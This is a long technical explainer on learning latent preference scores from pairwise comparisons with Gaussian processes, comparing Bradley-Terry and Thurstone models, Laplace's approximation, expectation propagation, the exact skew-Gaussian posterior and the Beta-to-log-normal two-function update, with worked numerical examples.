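# Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons with Gaussian processes and a closed-form posterior

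## Comparisons, latent scores and Gaussian processes

Preference learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that infers how much people value things from the choices they make between them. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two items and picks the better one. Psychologists have worked with such data since the 1920s and food technologists since the 1950s, largely because people find it easier to say, for example, which of two samples tastes better than to score either one. Developers of language models now collect comparisons for much the same reason.

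A person judging a chatbot might read pairs of its answers and mark the better one in each pair. Fifty answers make 1,225 possible pairs, and the person will compare perhaps 200 of them. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, simulates a case of this size, with eight numbers representing each answer and noise in a tenth of the labels. The developer wants a score for answers that nobody has compared, including ones the chatbot has yet to write, and a measure of how far to trust that score. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, can in principle provide both.

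### From choices to scores

Each record holds an ordered pair of items, x and x′, and a label that is 1 if the judge preferred x and 0 if the judge preferred x′. The same pair may appear several times with different labels, since people are not consistent. The analyst assumes that each item x has a latent score u(x), a number that is not observed and must be inferred from the labels.

This assumption holds for a perfectly consistent judge. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) restates the relevant result from economics, which requires two conditions. The judge never prefers both x to y and y to x, and if x is not better than z, and z is not better than y, then x is not better than y. When both conditions hold over a finite set of items, some function u gives the preferred item the higher value in every pair. If the judge's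 answers to the same comparison vary, the scores have to determine the probability of each answer instead of the answer itself.

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 while score differences can take any value, so a model has to convert one into the other. The usual conversion is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). An even chance has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has log-odds of about 1, and an 88% chance about 2. Replacing p by 1 − p reverses the sign. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns log-odds back into a probability. The Bradley-Terry model sets the log-odds of a win equal to the difference of the two scores:

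P(x beats x′) = σ(u(x) − u(x′)) = exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(x′)))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) starts from the second form, in which each item has a positive strength equal to the exponential of its score. The probability that an item wins is its strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths.

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) fits the model to a taste test of four variants of one product. Tasters made 372 comparisons, but none between the third and fourth variants. The fitted strengths, scaled to sum to 1, were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. These strengths imply that tasters would prefer the second variant to the first 83% of the time; they did so in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. The strengths also imply a 62% probability that tasters would prefer the third variant to the fourth, from 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), which is log-odds of 0.47.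 Bradley's test of fit gave no reason to doubt the model, but with five observed pairs and four items it had only two degrees of freedom, which limited its ability to detect a poor fit.

Thurstone's model is older, from 1927, and starts from the psychology of the judge. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed that an item evokes a response in the observer which fluctuates from one occasion to the next, with a normal distribution around a typical value. The observer prefers whichever item evokes the larger response on that occasion. In the simplest version (his Case V) the responses to all items fluctuate equally and independently, and their common standard deviation serves as the unit of the scale. This gives

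P(x beats x′) = Φ((u(x) − u(x′))/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Statisticians call this a probit model. Both models follow from one recipe, as Benavoli and Azzimonti's literature review points out: add independent noise to each score and compare the sums. Gaussian noise leads to Thurstone's model, and Gumbel noise, a skewed distribution that statisticians use for maxima, leads to Bradley-Terry.

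The choice between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models seldom matters much in practice, and Bradley reports very similar results from the two in applications. If both curves are scaled so that a certain gap in score gives the better item an 80% chance of winning, doubling the gap raises that chance to 94.1% under Bradley-Terry and 95.4% under Thurstone. Tripling it gives 98.5% and 99.4%. The models differ on upsets between very unequal items, which at three times the gap are more than twice as likely under Bradley-Terry.

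Both models depend on the scores only through the difference u(x) − u(x′), so adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons alone whether the answers in a collection are all good or all bad, and something other than the data has to fix the overall level of the scores. Bradley makes the strengths sum to 1, while Thurstone sets one item's score to zero. If the items fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own free constant, which is why Bradley requires a design in which comparisons connect all the items.

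The data do carry information about the unit of the scale, because doubling every score under Bradley-Terry pushes the choice probabilities towards 0 and 1. This depends on the judge being inconsistent. If the judge always chose the option with the higher score, any increasing transformation of u would fit the choices equally well, and only the ranking would have meaning.

### A distribution over functions

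Fitting a strength to each of four variants doesn't give a score for a fifth. To score an unseen item, u has to be a function of the item's features, so that comparisons involving one item also inform the scores of similar items. For text, the features can come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a passage.

*Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's standard textbook on Gaussian processes, defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. For a random function f, the variables are its values, one for each possible input. The scores of any finite set of answers therefore have a multivariate normal prior. Adding more answers to the set does not change the distribution for those already in it, so a user need not decide in advance which answers will need a score.

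Two ingredients specify the process completely. One is a mean function, which users commonly set to zero. The other is the kernel k(x, x′), the prior covariance between f(x) and f(x′), and it holds the assumptions about which items resemble each other. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²/ℓⱼ²)

where the sum runs over the features. Here s² is the prior variance of any single value, and the length-scale ℓⱼ is roughly the distance in feature j over which the function can change appreciably. With one feature and s = ℓ = 1, the correlation between two values is 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3. Used as a prior for scores, a zero-mean process also settles the question of the added constant, by pulling scores towards zero. That is a convention, and the comparisons offer no evidence for or against it.

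Now suppose that numerical measurements are available: values y₁, …, yₙ at inputs x₁, …, xₙ, with yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + eᵢ. Each error eᵢ is Gaussian with mean zero and its own known variance σᵢ², and the errors are independent. Let K be the n × n matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), D the diagonal matrix of the noise variances, y the column of measurements, and k(x), with a single argument, the column of covariances k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ). With a zero prior mean, the posterior is again a Gaussian process, and its mean and covariance are

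m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + D)⁻¹ y

c(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x)ᵀ (K + D)⁻¹ k(x′)

If the prior mean is not zero, we subtract it from the measurements first and add it to m(x) afterwards. Textbook versions often give every measurement the same variance, which makes D a multiple of the identity matrix, but the algebra also holds when the variances differ.

The measurements y appear in the posterior mean but not in the posterior covariance, so with a fixed kernel and known noise, a user can work out in advance how uncertain f will be after a measurement. Anders, Nicoli and colleagues (2024) use this property in *Adaptive Observation Cost Control for Variational Quantum Eigensolvers*, where they look for the lowest energy of a quantum system. Each of their measurements averages hundreds or thousands of repeated runs of a quantum circuit, so σᵢ² falls as the number of runs rises. Before measuring at each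 step, their algorithm finds the smallest number of runs that will bring the posterior variance below a threshold.

As an example with one observation, suppose that an answer's only feature is its length in hundreds of words, that s = ℓ = 1, and that a 200-word answer has a measured score of 1.2 with noise variance 0.5. Then K + D is the single number 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the posterior at three lengths is as follows.

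| Length of answer | Prior covariance with the measured score | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 1 | 1.2/1.5 = 0.80 | 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33 |
| 300 words | 0.61 | 0.61 × 0.80 = 0.49 | 1 − 0.61²/1.5 = 0.75 |
| 500 words | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At 200 words, the estimate moves two thirds of the way from the prior mean to the measurement. At 300 words, it moves less and the uncertainty shrinks less, and at 500 words the measurement has practically no effect. *Gaussian Processes*, a chapter from a textbook on Bayesian optimization, explains that a single observation shrinks the standard deviation by the factor √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the prior correlation between the measurement and the value of interest. This factor is the same whatever the measured value.

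The noise variance determines how much weight a measurement gets. With σ² = 5 instead of 0.5, the same reading of 1.2 would have moved the estimate at 200 words only to 0.20 and left a variance of 0.83. Adding a second reading of −1 with σ² = 5 to the original one, which had σ² = 0.5, lowers the posterior mean at 200 words only from 0.80 to 0.69, even though the two readings disagree. The variance also falls slightly, from 0.33 to 0.31.

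### Variances of differences

Let g and h be two independent Gaussian processes with kernels k_g and k_h. Their difference g − h is also a Gaussian process. At any finite set of inputs the values of g and h together form one Gaussian vector, and subtraction, being linear, turns a Gaussian vector into another. The means subtract, but the covariances add:

var(g(x) − h(x)) = k_g(x, x) + k_h(x, x)

The variance of g(x) − h(x) is the sum of the variances of g(x) and h(x), because squaring removes the minus sign and independence makes the cross term zero. If g(x) has a standard deviation of 0.6 and h(x) has one of 0.8, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.0. The same rule holds for the posteriors of g and h if each measurement involves only one function and the measurement errors are independent.

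The difference between the values of *one* function at two inputs calls for another formula, because those values usually depend on each other:

var(f(x) − f(x′)) = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)

With the example's kernel, this prior variance is 0 when the two inputs coincide, 0.79 at distance 1 and 1.98 at distance 3. The last value is close to 2, the variance of the difference between two independent functions with the same kernel at any input. Thurstone needed the same correction in the general form of his law. He observed that a judge in a generous mood may see more excellence than usual in both of two handwriting specimens, so the spread of the difference depends on the correlation between the two responses.

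After data arrive, the posterior covariance c replaces k. In the worked example, the posterior variances of the scores at 200 and 300 words are 0.33 and 0.75, which add up to 1.09 before rounding. Because the posterior covariance between the two scores is 0.20, the variance of their difference is only 0.68. Combining the two scores' error bars as if they were independent would overstate the uncertainty about which answer is better.

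The invariance to an added constant also appears in the kernel. Adding a number b to the kernel everywhere is equivalent to adding one random constant, with variance b, to the whole function. This raises the variance of every score by b but leaves the variance of f(x) − f(x′) unchanged, because the constant cancels. Two independent functions g and h have separate random constants, which do not cancel, so adding b to both kernels raises the variance of g(x) − h(x) by 2b.

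The regression formulas need numbers, but a comparison supplies only a yes or a no. The formulas can handle measurements that involve two items, because, as *Gaussian Processes* explains, the exact update also works for linear combinations of function values measured with Gaussian noise. For example, it would work if a judge reported that one answer was better than another by 1.3, with a known error variance. When the judge only picks the better answer, we have neither the value y nor the variance σ². The probability of that choice depends on the scores through the logistic function or Φ, and neither has the shape of a Gaussian density in the scores. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* notes that the posterior from a Gaussian process prior and Bradley-Terry labels is no longer a Gaussian process, so users ordinarily approximate it.

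## Why a comparison breaks the exact update, and the usual remedies

The model that most researchers combine with a Gaussian process prior for comparisons comes from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. The scores u have a zero-mean Gaussian process prior, and the judge chooses as in Thurstone's Case V, except that the Gaussian error on each score has an adjustable variance σ²:

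P(x beats x′) = Φ((u(x) − u(x′))/(√2 σ))

The prior is the new part. Given the scores, the joint probability of the labels is the product of one such factor per label.

Multiplying the factors assumes that errors are independent across comparisons. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that this fails if an item has the same error in every comparison, as when an answer's formatting breaks and every judge sees the broken version. They simulated 80 comparisons among 16 room temperatures, never repeating a pair, with one fixed error per temperature. The model that multiplies the factors treated the errors as part of the utility function and clearly understated its uncertainty.

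### Where the Gaussian shape goes

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic. In regression with Gaussian noise the log prior and the log likelihood are both quadratic in the function's values, and so is their sum, which is why the posterior stays Gaussian. For comparisons among n items, let u be the column of their scores and K their prior covariance matrix. The log posterior is

log p(u | labels) = −½ uᵀK⁻¹u + Σₖ log Φ(zₖ) + constant

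where zₖ is the winner's score minus the loser's in comparison k, divided by √2 σ. The function log Φ(z) is not quadratic. It behaves roughly like −z²/2 when z is very negative, but levels off at zero when z is large. A label therefore counts heavily against scores that put the loser far ahead, and hardly distinguishes between scores that put the winner a little ahead and scores that put it a long way ahead.

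Suppose a judge prefers a 200-word answer to a 300-word one. With the kernel of the earlier example, the gap between their scores has prior mean 0 and variance 0.79. If the judge never errs, the label removes the negative half of this bell curve, so the posterior peaks at its edge, a gap of zero, while its mean is 0.71. Errors by the judge smooth this edge. With σ = 0.1 the curve is still lopsided, but with σ = 1 the label is such weak evidence that the posterior looks almost Gaussian.

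### Laplace's approximation

Chu and Ghahramani replace the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. This is Laplace's approximation, and it takes two steps.

The first step is to find the peak, or mode, by minimising

S(u) = ½ uᵀK⁻¹u − Σₖ log Φ(zₖ)

Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Newton's method starts from a guess u, computes the gradient g and the second-derivative matrix H of S at u, replaces u with u − H⁻¹g, and repeats until u barely changes.

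The second step uses the curvature at the mode û. The matrix of second derivatives is H = K⁻¹ + Λ, where K⁻¹ comes from the prior and Λ from the labels. Writing φ for the standard normal density and rₖ for φ(zₖ)/Φ(zₖ), comparison k contributes the weight

wₖ = (rₖ² + zₖrₖ)/(2σ²)

Comparison k adds wₖ to the diagonal entries of Λ for its two items and −wₖ to the two off-diagonal entries for that pair. The approximate posterior is then Gaussian with mean û and covariance (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹.

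In the example with σ = 1, only the gap matters. Newton's method starts at 0, moves to 0.355 and settles at 0.358. The curvature there is 1.27 from the prior plus 0.29 from the label, so the variance is 1/1.56 = 0.64. The exact regression formulas would give the same mean and variance for a direct measurement of the gap of 1.93 with noise variance 3.46. Laplace's method thus also replaces a label with a numerical measurement, but the search produces the values 1.93 and 3.46, and another comparison involving either answer would generally change them.

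For new items, the posterior mean is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹û, and the covariance follows the regression formula with Λ⁻¹ in place of the noise matrix D. Λ has no inverse, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged, so a small positive number is added to its diagonal. If the difference between two items' scores has posterior mean m and variance v, the first item beats the second with probability Φ(m/√(v + 2σ²)).

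Most of the computing time goes to algebra on an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³. Here n is the number of distinct items, so in the chatbot example it stays at 50 however many comparisons the judge labels. The same calculation also approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of all the labels with the scores averaged out. Chu and Ghahramani maximise this approximation to choose the kernel's parameters and σ.

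With comparisons, a user loses a convenient property of regression, which is that the posterior variance can be worked out before the outcome is known. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) stress in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* that Λ depends on the mode and hence on the outcomes of the comparisons. Their algorithm therefore has to compute the variance for both of the judge's possible answers and weight the two by their probabilities.

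### Matching the mean and covariance

A Gaussian could copy the posterior's mean and covariance instead of its peak. After a single comparison under the probit model, both have exact formulas. Let the current beliefs about the scores be Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and suppose that item i beats item j. Define

- m = μᵢ − μⱼ and v = Σᵢᵢ + Σⱼⱼ − 2Σᵢⱼ, the mean and variance of the gap
- a = column i of Σ minus column j, the covariance of every score with the gap
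- s = √(v + 2σ²), t = m/s and β = φ(t)/Φ(t)

The update is

new mean = μ + (β/s) a

new covariance = Σ − (β(β + t)/s²) a aᵀ

The factor β is larger when the result is more surprising. It is 0.80 when the two items were expected to score equally, 0.06 when the winner was expected to be ahead by two units of s, and 2.37 when it was expected to be behind by two. The update also moves the scores of items that were never compared, in proportion to their covariance with the gap.

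Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, adapt this update to Bradley-Terry labels by replacing 2σ² with 8/π, about 2.55, which gives the normal curve the same slope at zero as the logistic function. They need a fast update because they examine every possible next comparison under both outcomes, which would require 380 separate sampling runs for 20 items. They do use sampling to estimate the scores.

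The formulas require Gaussian beliefs before each label, so anyone processing a list of comparisons has to replace the true posterior with a Gaussian after each one. The errors can build up, and the result depends on the order of the list. Expectation propagation, a method from 2001, addresses this by revisiting each label. It stores each label's contribution as a Gaussian-shaped factor. On each visit, it removes one factor, puts the true probability Φ(zₖ) in its place, matches the mean and covariance again, and derives a new factor from the result. It cycles through the labels until the factors stop changing. The final mean and covariance are usually close to the true ones, but not exactly equal when there are several labels.

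### The exact posterior under the probit model

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems*, showed that the probit model has an exact posterior, which they call a skew Gaussian process. Its values at any finite set of inputs follow a skew-normal distribution, a Gaussian density multiplied by a normal cumulative probability. For m comparisons, let W be the matrix with one row per comparison, holding 1/(√2 σ) in the winner's column, −1/(√2 σ) in the loser's and zeros elsewhere. Then

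p(u | labels) = N(u; 0, K) × Φₘ(Wu) / P

Here N(u; 0, K) is the prior density, and Φₘ(Wu) is the product of the m factors Φ(zₖ). The constant P is the prior probability of the observed labels. It equals the probability that m jointly Gaussian variables, with mean zero and covariance WKWᵀ + I, are all positive.

The posterior has a closed form in a weaker sense than in regression. A finite list of matrices, each computed from the data by ordinary algebra, specifies the posterior completely. The location and kernel in that list are still those of the prior, and the labels enter only through the parameters that govern skewness, with one extra dimension for every comparison. The list does not include the posterior mean or variance. Computing those, or the probability that one item beats another, requires evaluating multivariate normal probabilities such as P. P is ½ for one comparison and has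 an arcsine formula for two, but for 200 comparisons it is a 200-dimensional integral with no elementary formula.

In practice, people sample from the posterior. Benavoli and Azzimonti's method is easiest to explain in terms of the noisy gaps, each of which is the winner's noisy score minus the loser's in one comparison. Before the judge answers, the m noisy gaps are jointly Gaussian, with covariance WKWᵀ + I in units of √2 σ. From the labels, we learn only that every gap is positive. The algorithm draws a set of gaps from the Gaussian truncated to positive values, then treats them as numerical measurements, so the scores given the gaps follow from ordinary regression. Repeating this produces draws from the exact posterior, and the same draws of the gaps can be reused for any number of new items.

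Drawing from the truncated Gaussian is the hard part. Benavoli and Azzimonti use linear elliptical slice sampling, which draws a new point from the untruncated distribution and passes an ellipse through that point and the current one. It then finds the arcs of the ellipse that satisfy all the inequalities and picks a random point on them. The sampler rejects no draws, but successive draws are correlated. Gibbs sampling, which redraws one gap at a time given the others, is an alternative.

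None of this carries over to Bradley-Terry labels. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that a logistic likelihood has no corresponding formula for the posterior. Jayasinghe and colleagues sample the posterior with Pólya-Gamma augmentation, which gives each comparison an auxiliary random number ω. If the ω's were known, each label would act as a measurement of the gap between the two scores, equal to 1/(2ω) in the winner's favour with noise variance 1/ω, and the posterior would be Gaussian. The sampler alternates between drawing the ω's given the scores and the scores given the ω's. Averaging over the ω's gives a mixture of Gaussians, which is generally not Gaussian.

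### How large the errors are

With one comparison, the mean and variance of the gap's exact posterior have simple formulas, so we can calculate the error of each approximation. The table lists these errors for the two answers above.

| Judge | Method | Mean gap | Variance of gap | Probability that the 200-word answer has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy (σ = 1) | Exact | 0.38 | 0.65 | 68% |
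| Noisy (σ = 1) | Laplace | 0.36 | 0.64 | 67% |
| Noisy (σ = 1) | Moment matching | 0.38 | 0.65 | 68% |
| Nearly consistent (σ = 0.1) | Exact | 0.70 | 0.30 | 95% |
| Nearly consistent (σ = 0.1) | Laplace | 0.29 | 0.15 | 77% |
| Nearly consistent (σ = 0.1) | Moment matching | 0.70 | 0.30 | 90% |

The choice of method makes almost no difference for the noisy judge. For the nearly consistent one, Laplace's approximation is centered near the edge of the truncated curve, with less than half the correct mean and half the correct variance. Moment matching gets both right by construction, but its symmetric curve still extends to negative gaps and understates the probability.

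The skew also matters when there are many comparisons. Benavoli and Azzimonti, citing Takeno and colleagues' *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2023), report that sampling from the skewed posterior is more accurate than Laplace's approximation or expectation propagation, because both approximate the posterior with a symmetric distribution.

Benavoli and colleagues ran a one-dimensional test with 45 comparisons among 25 random points. The true utility was cos(5x) + exp(−x²/2), and all methods shared one prior, with length-scale 0.33 and variance 50. They plotted the posterior of each point's score minus that of the best point. The exact posterior was strongly skewed, and neither Laplace's approximation nor expectation propagation reproduced its mean and 95% interval well. In a second test, the data were numerical measurements on the left part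 of the range and 30 comparisons on the right. The methods agreed on the left, but on the right Laplace's approximation heavily underestimated both the mean and the spread, while expectation propagation inflated the variance to cover the long tail. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020), also reports that Laplace's approximation heavily underestimates the mean and spread.

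These experiments favour the exact method because their judges rarely err or their priors allow very large gaps in score. People are often less consistent, as Bradley's tasters were. Jayasinghe and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed set of items, the Bradley-Terry posterior approaches a Gaussian as comparisons accumulate, provided that information about every difference in score grows steadily. Laplace's approximation is therefore probably adequate when labels are noisy and judges compare each item many times. It is least reliable with a few near-certain labels. With a flexible kernel, many items may have only a few such labels even when the whole data set is large.

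Among Gaussian approximations, expectation propagation has the better record. Benavoli and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison by Nickisch and Rasmussen that found it the most accurate for ordinary yes-or-no classification and only slightly slower than Laplace's method. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) explains that it usually covers more of the posterior's mass because it aims at the mean and variance.

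Laplace's approximation is still a common default, especially in preferential Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a person's favourite option through comparisons. Menn and colleagues describe Gaussian processes on pairwise data as the standard model for many methods in that field, and they use Chu and Ghahramani's approximation. *DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree but keeps Laplace's method for the scores at the leaves, citing its computational simplicity. Benavoli and Azzimonti, who sample the exact posterior in their own software, still use Laplace's approximation to choose the kernel's parameters.

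All these methods have to search, cycle or sample, except for a single pass of moment matching. The result of that pass depends on the order of the labels. The two-function update avoids both problems by fixing a numerical target and a noise variance for every label in advance, on each of two independent functions, but its posterior is exact only for those substitute measurements. In the table, n is the number of distinct items and m is the number of comparisons.

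| Method | What is exact | What is iterated | Main cost | Gaussian result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's approximation | Peak of the posterior and curvature there | Newton steps | n³ per step | Yes |
| One-step moment matching | Mean and covariance after one probit label, starting from a Gaussian | Nothing; one pass through the labels | n² per label | Yes |
| Expectation propagation | Each separate matching step, with probit labels | Passes through all the labels | mn² per pass | Yes |
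| Skew Gaussian process | The whole posterior, with probit labels | Sampling of the noisy gaps | m³ once, plus sampling | No |
| Pólya-Gamma sampling | The whole posterior in the limit of many draws, with logistic labels | Draws of ω and of the scores | n³ per round | No |
| Two-function update | The regression algebra, given the substitute measurements | Nothing | m³ for each function | Yes |

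## Turning one label into two Gaussian observations

The two-function update comes from research on classification, the task of predicting the labels of new inputs from labeled examples. Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018) introduced it for any number of classes in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) adapted it to two classes in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* and added a setting for the weight of a single label. They were studying which concepts a neural network represents, so their inputs were activations, the numbers a network computes internally for an image. With comparisons, the input is an ordered pair of items, and a positive label means the judge preferred the first one.

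### A Beta distribution for the probability

Let p be the unknown probability that a single input's label is positive. Statisticians often describe an unknown probability with a Beta distribution. With positive parameters a and b, its density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). The prior here is Beta(ε, ε), which has a mean of one half for any ε. If ε is below 1, the density is highest near 0 and 1, which suits a judge who nearly always gives the same answer to the same question. If ε equals 1, all values of p are equally likely, and if ε is above 1, the density peaks at one half.

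A positive label has probability p, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by p, which gives Beta(ε + 1, ε). A negative label gives Beta(ε, ε + 1). The parameters behave like counts of positive and negative labels, each starting at ε. Milios and colleagues add 1 for each label. Wang and colleagues instead add a label strength s, which they require to be at least 1, so a positive label gives Beta(ε + s, ε). This multiplies the prior density by pˢ, as if the judge had given the same answer s times.

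After one positive label, the mean of p is (ε + s)/(2ε + s). With ε = 0.1, the mean is 0.917 for s = 1 and 0.981 for s = 5, the strength Wang and colleagues chose for their probing experiments. With s fixed at 1, ε alone determines how far a label moves p. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026), which uses the 2018 method, describes ε as setting how certain each label is.

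Updating a Beta distribution takes only addition. But if each pair of answers has its own Beta distribution, a label for one pair has no effect on the others, even though similar pairs should have similar probabilities. Hobbhahn and Hennig (2021) make this point in *Laplace Matching for fast Approximate Inference in Latent Gaussian Models* about the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two classes. A Gaussian process can link the pairs, but it needs Gaussian quantities to work with.

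### From Beta to Gamma to log-normal

The first step towards Gaussian quantities is exact. A Gamma distribution with count c (usually called its shape parameter) describes a positive random number t with density t^(c−1) e^(−t)/Γ(c), where Γ(c) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Its mean and its variance both equal c. If t_α and t_β are independent Gamma variables with counts a and b, then

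p = t_α/(t_α + t_β)

has a Beta(a, b) distribution. It follows that p/(1 − p) = t_α/t_β, and so the log-odds are log t_α − log t_β. A positive label raises the count of t_α from ε to ε + s and leaves t_β alone.

The logarithm of a Gamma variable is not Gaussian, so the second step is an approximation. A log-normal variable is one whose logarithm is Gaussian. If that logarithm has mean m and variance v, the variable itself has mean exp(m + v/2) and variance (exp(v) − 1) exp(2m + v). Milios and colleagues replace each Gamma variable with the log-normal variable that has the same mean and variance, which requires

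exp(m + v/2) = c

(exp(v) − 1) exp(2m + v) = c

Squaring the first equation gives exp(2m + v) = c². The second then becomes (exp(v) − 1)c² = c, so exp(v) = 1 + 1/c, and the solution is

v = log(1/c + 1)

m = log(c) − v/2

The final step extends the model from one input to many by replacing log t_α and log t_β with two independent Gaussian processes, f_α and f_β. Wang and colleagues give both functions a constant prior mean of log(ε) − v/2 and a kernel with k(x, x) = v, where v = log(1/ε + 1), so that the prior at each input is the log-normal version of Beta(ε, ε). Each label provides one pseudo-observation of each function, with m as the measured value and v as the noise variance. With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, a positive label produces these numbers.

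| Function | Count | Prior mean and variance | Target m | Noise variance v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_α (favoured side) | 5.1 | −3.50, 2.40 | 1.54 | 0.179 |
| f_β (other side) | 0.1 | −3.50, 2.40 | −3.50 | 2.40 |

For a negative label, the two functions swap their values in the last two columns. The standard regression formulas give the posterior of each function, and their difference, f = f_α − f_β, gives the log-odds.

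The noise variance v comes from the spread of a Gamma variable, and a user should not add it again when predicting. *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification* (Williams, Tetali and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of adding it on a simulated problem with three well-separated classes and ε = 0.01, classifying each test point from a single random draw. Draws from the posterior of the functions produced no errors, but draws that included the pseudo-observation noise misclassified 7.6% of the points. Averaging many draws reduces this error.

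### The side that the label does not favour

For f_β, the target in the table equals the prior mean and the noise variance equals the prior variance. If no other labelled input is nearby, the label leaves the mean of f_β at −3.50 and halves its variance, from 2.40 to 1.20. The same update raises the mean of f_α by 4.69, to 1.19, and reduces its variance to 0.17. The mean of the log-odds rises from 0 to 4.69, and their variance falls from 4.80 to 1.37.

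An observation at the prior mean still affects the posterior when there are other labels nearby. Suppose input A has a positive label and input B lies one length-scale away under a squared-exponential kernel. The label at A raises the mean of f_α at B to 2.85 above the prior mean. If B then receives a negative label, this adds a pseudo-observation of f_α at B equal to the prior mean, and the rise at B shrinks from 2.85 to 1.72. The rise at A shrinks only from 4.69 to 4.62, because the observation at A is much more precise.

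All this depends on the prior mean that Wang and colleagues chose. Milios and colleagues use a prior mean of zero, so a target of −3.50 pulls the function down even at an isolated input.

An ordinary two-class Gaussian process classifier needs only one function, because the negative class's function is the positive class's with its sign reversed. Milios and colleagues point out that f_α and f_β do not mirror each other, since each label gives them different noise variances. One positive label moves f_α a long way and greatly reduces its variance, but only reduces the variance of f_β. The predictions are still symmetric, because reversing every label in the data swaps the two functions, which reverses the sign of f and turns p into 1 − p.

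A single function can also work. Hobbhahn and Hennig approximate the log-odds of a Beta(a, b) variable by a Gaussian with mean log(a/b) and variance 1/a + 1/b. A positive label, represented by Beta(5.1, 0.1), becomes one pseudo-observation of 3.93 with noise variance 10.2, and a negative label becomes −3.93 with the same variance. They found this version competitive with the 2018 method on four two-class data sets. Williams and colleagues use one fewer function than there are classes, and choose the targets directly instead of deriving them from Gamma variables. This removes the log-normal approximation, but they report only a small improvement over the 2018 method. The approximation may therefore do little harm in practice, though it is crude in one respect.

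### How accurate the log-normal is

The exact mean and variance of log t are the digamma and trigamma functions of c, the first and second derivatives of log Γ(c). *Simulating from a gamma distribution with small shape parameter* (Liu, Martin and Syring, 2013) gives recurrences for checking these values by hand. The mean at c is the mean at c + 1 minus 1/c, and the variance at c is the variance at c + 1 plus 1/c². At c = 1.1 the mean is −0.42 and the variance is 1.43, so at c = 0.1 the mean is −0.42 − 10 = −10.42 and the variance is 1.43 + 100 = 101.4.

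The table compares these values with the log-normal ones and with two alternatives from *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference* (Bui, 2024). The first is Laplace's approximation to the density of log t, which Hobbhahn and Hennig also use. The second is a variational Gaussian, which minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the Gaussian to the true distribution, a standard measure of mismatch.

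| Gaussian for log t | Mean and variance at c = 0.1 | Mean and variance at c = 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mean and variance | −10.42, 101.4 | 1.53, 0.217 |
| Log-normal (two-function update) | −3.50, 2.40 | 1.54, 0.179 |
| Laplace | −2.30, 10.0 | 1.63, 0.196 |
| Variational | −7.30, 10.0 | 1.53, 0.196 |

For the favoured side, with a count of 5.1, the log-normal has almost the right mean and a variance that is 17% too small. Nearly all the error is in the pseudo-observation for the other side, whose count is only ε. With s = 1 the favoured side is less accurate too, because its count is then 1.1 and the log-normal variance is 0.65 instead of 1.43. The log-normal variance is too small at every count, because log(1 + 1/c) is always below 1/c and the exact variance is always above 1/c. *Optimal Gaussian approximations to the posterior for log-linear models with Diaconis-Ylvisaker priors* (2015)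 proves the bound on the exact variance for counts over one third. For smaller counts, the bound follows from the 1/c² term in the recurrence.

The error is large at c = 0.1 because log t has a long lower tail. Liu and colleagues prove that −c log t approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1 as c goes to zero, so at c = 0.1, log t is roughly −10 times an exponential variable with mean 1. It falls below −10 about 39% of the time, but less than once in 70,000 draws under the log-normal replacement.

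Using the exact mean and variance of log t would not obviously be better. A Gaussian with mean −10.42 and variance 101.4 extends far to the right as well as to the left, and would give t a mean of about e⁴⁰ instead of 0.1. The log-normal approximation fits the left tail of log t poorly but keeps t at about the right size. Bui plotted all four approximations for small counts and judged the log-normal and variational ones reasonable, whereas Laplace's put more probability where the true density is almost zero, and the one with the exact mean and variance was very wide.

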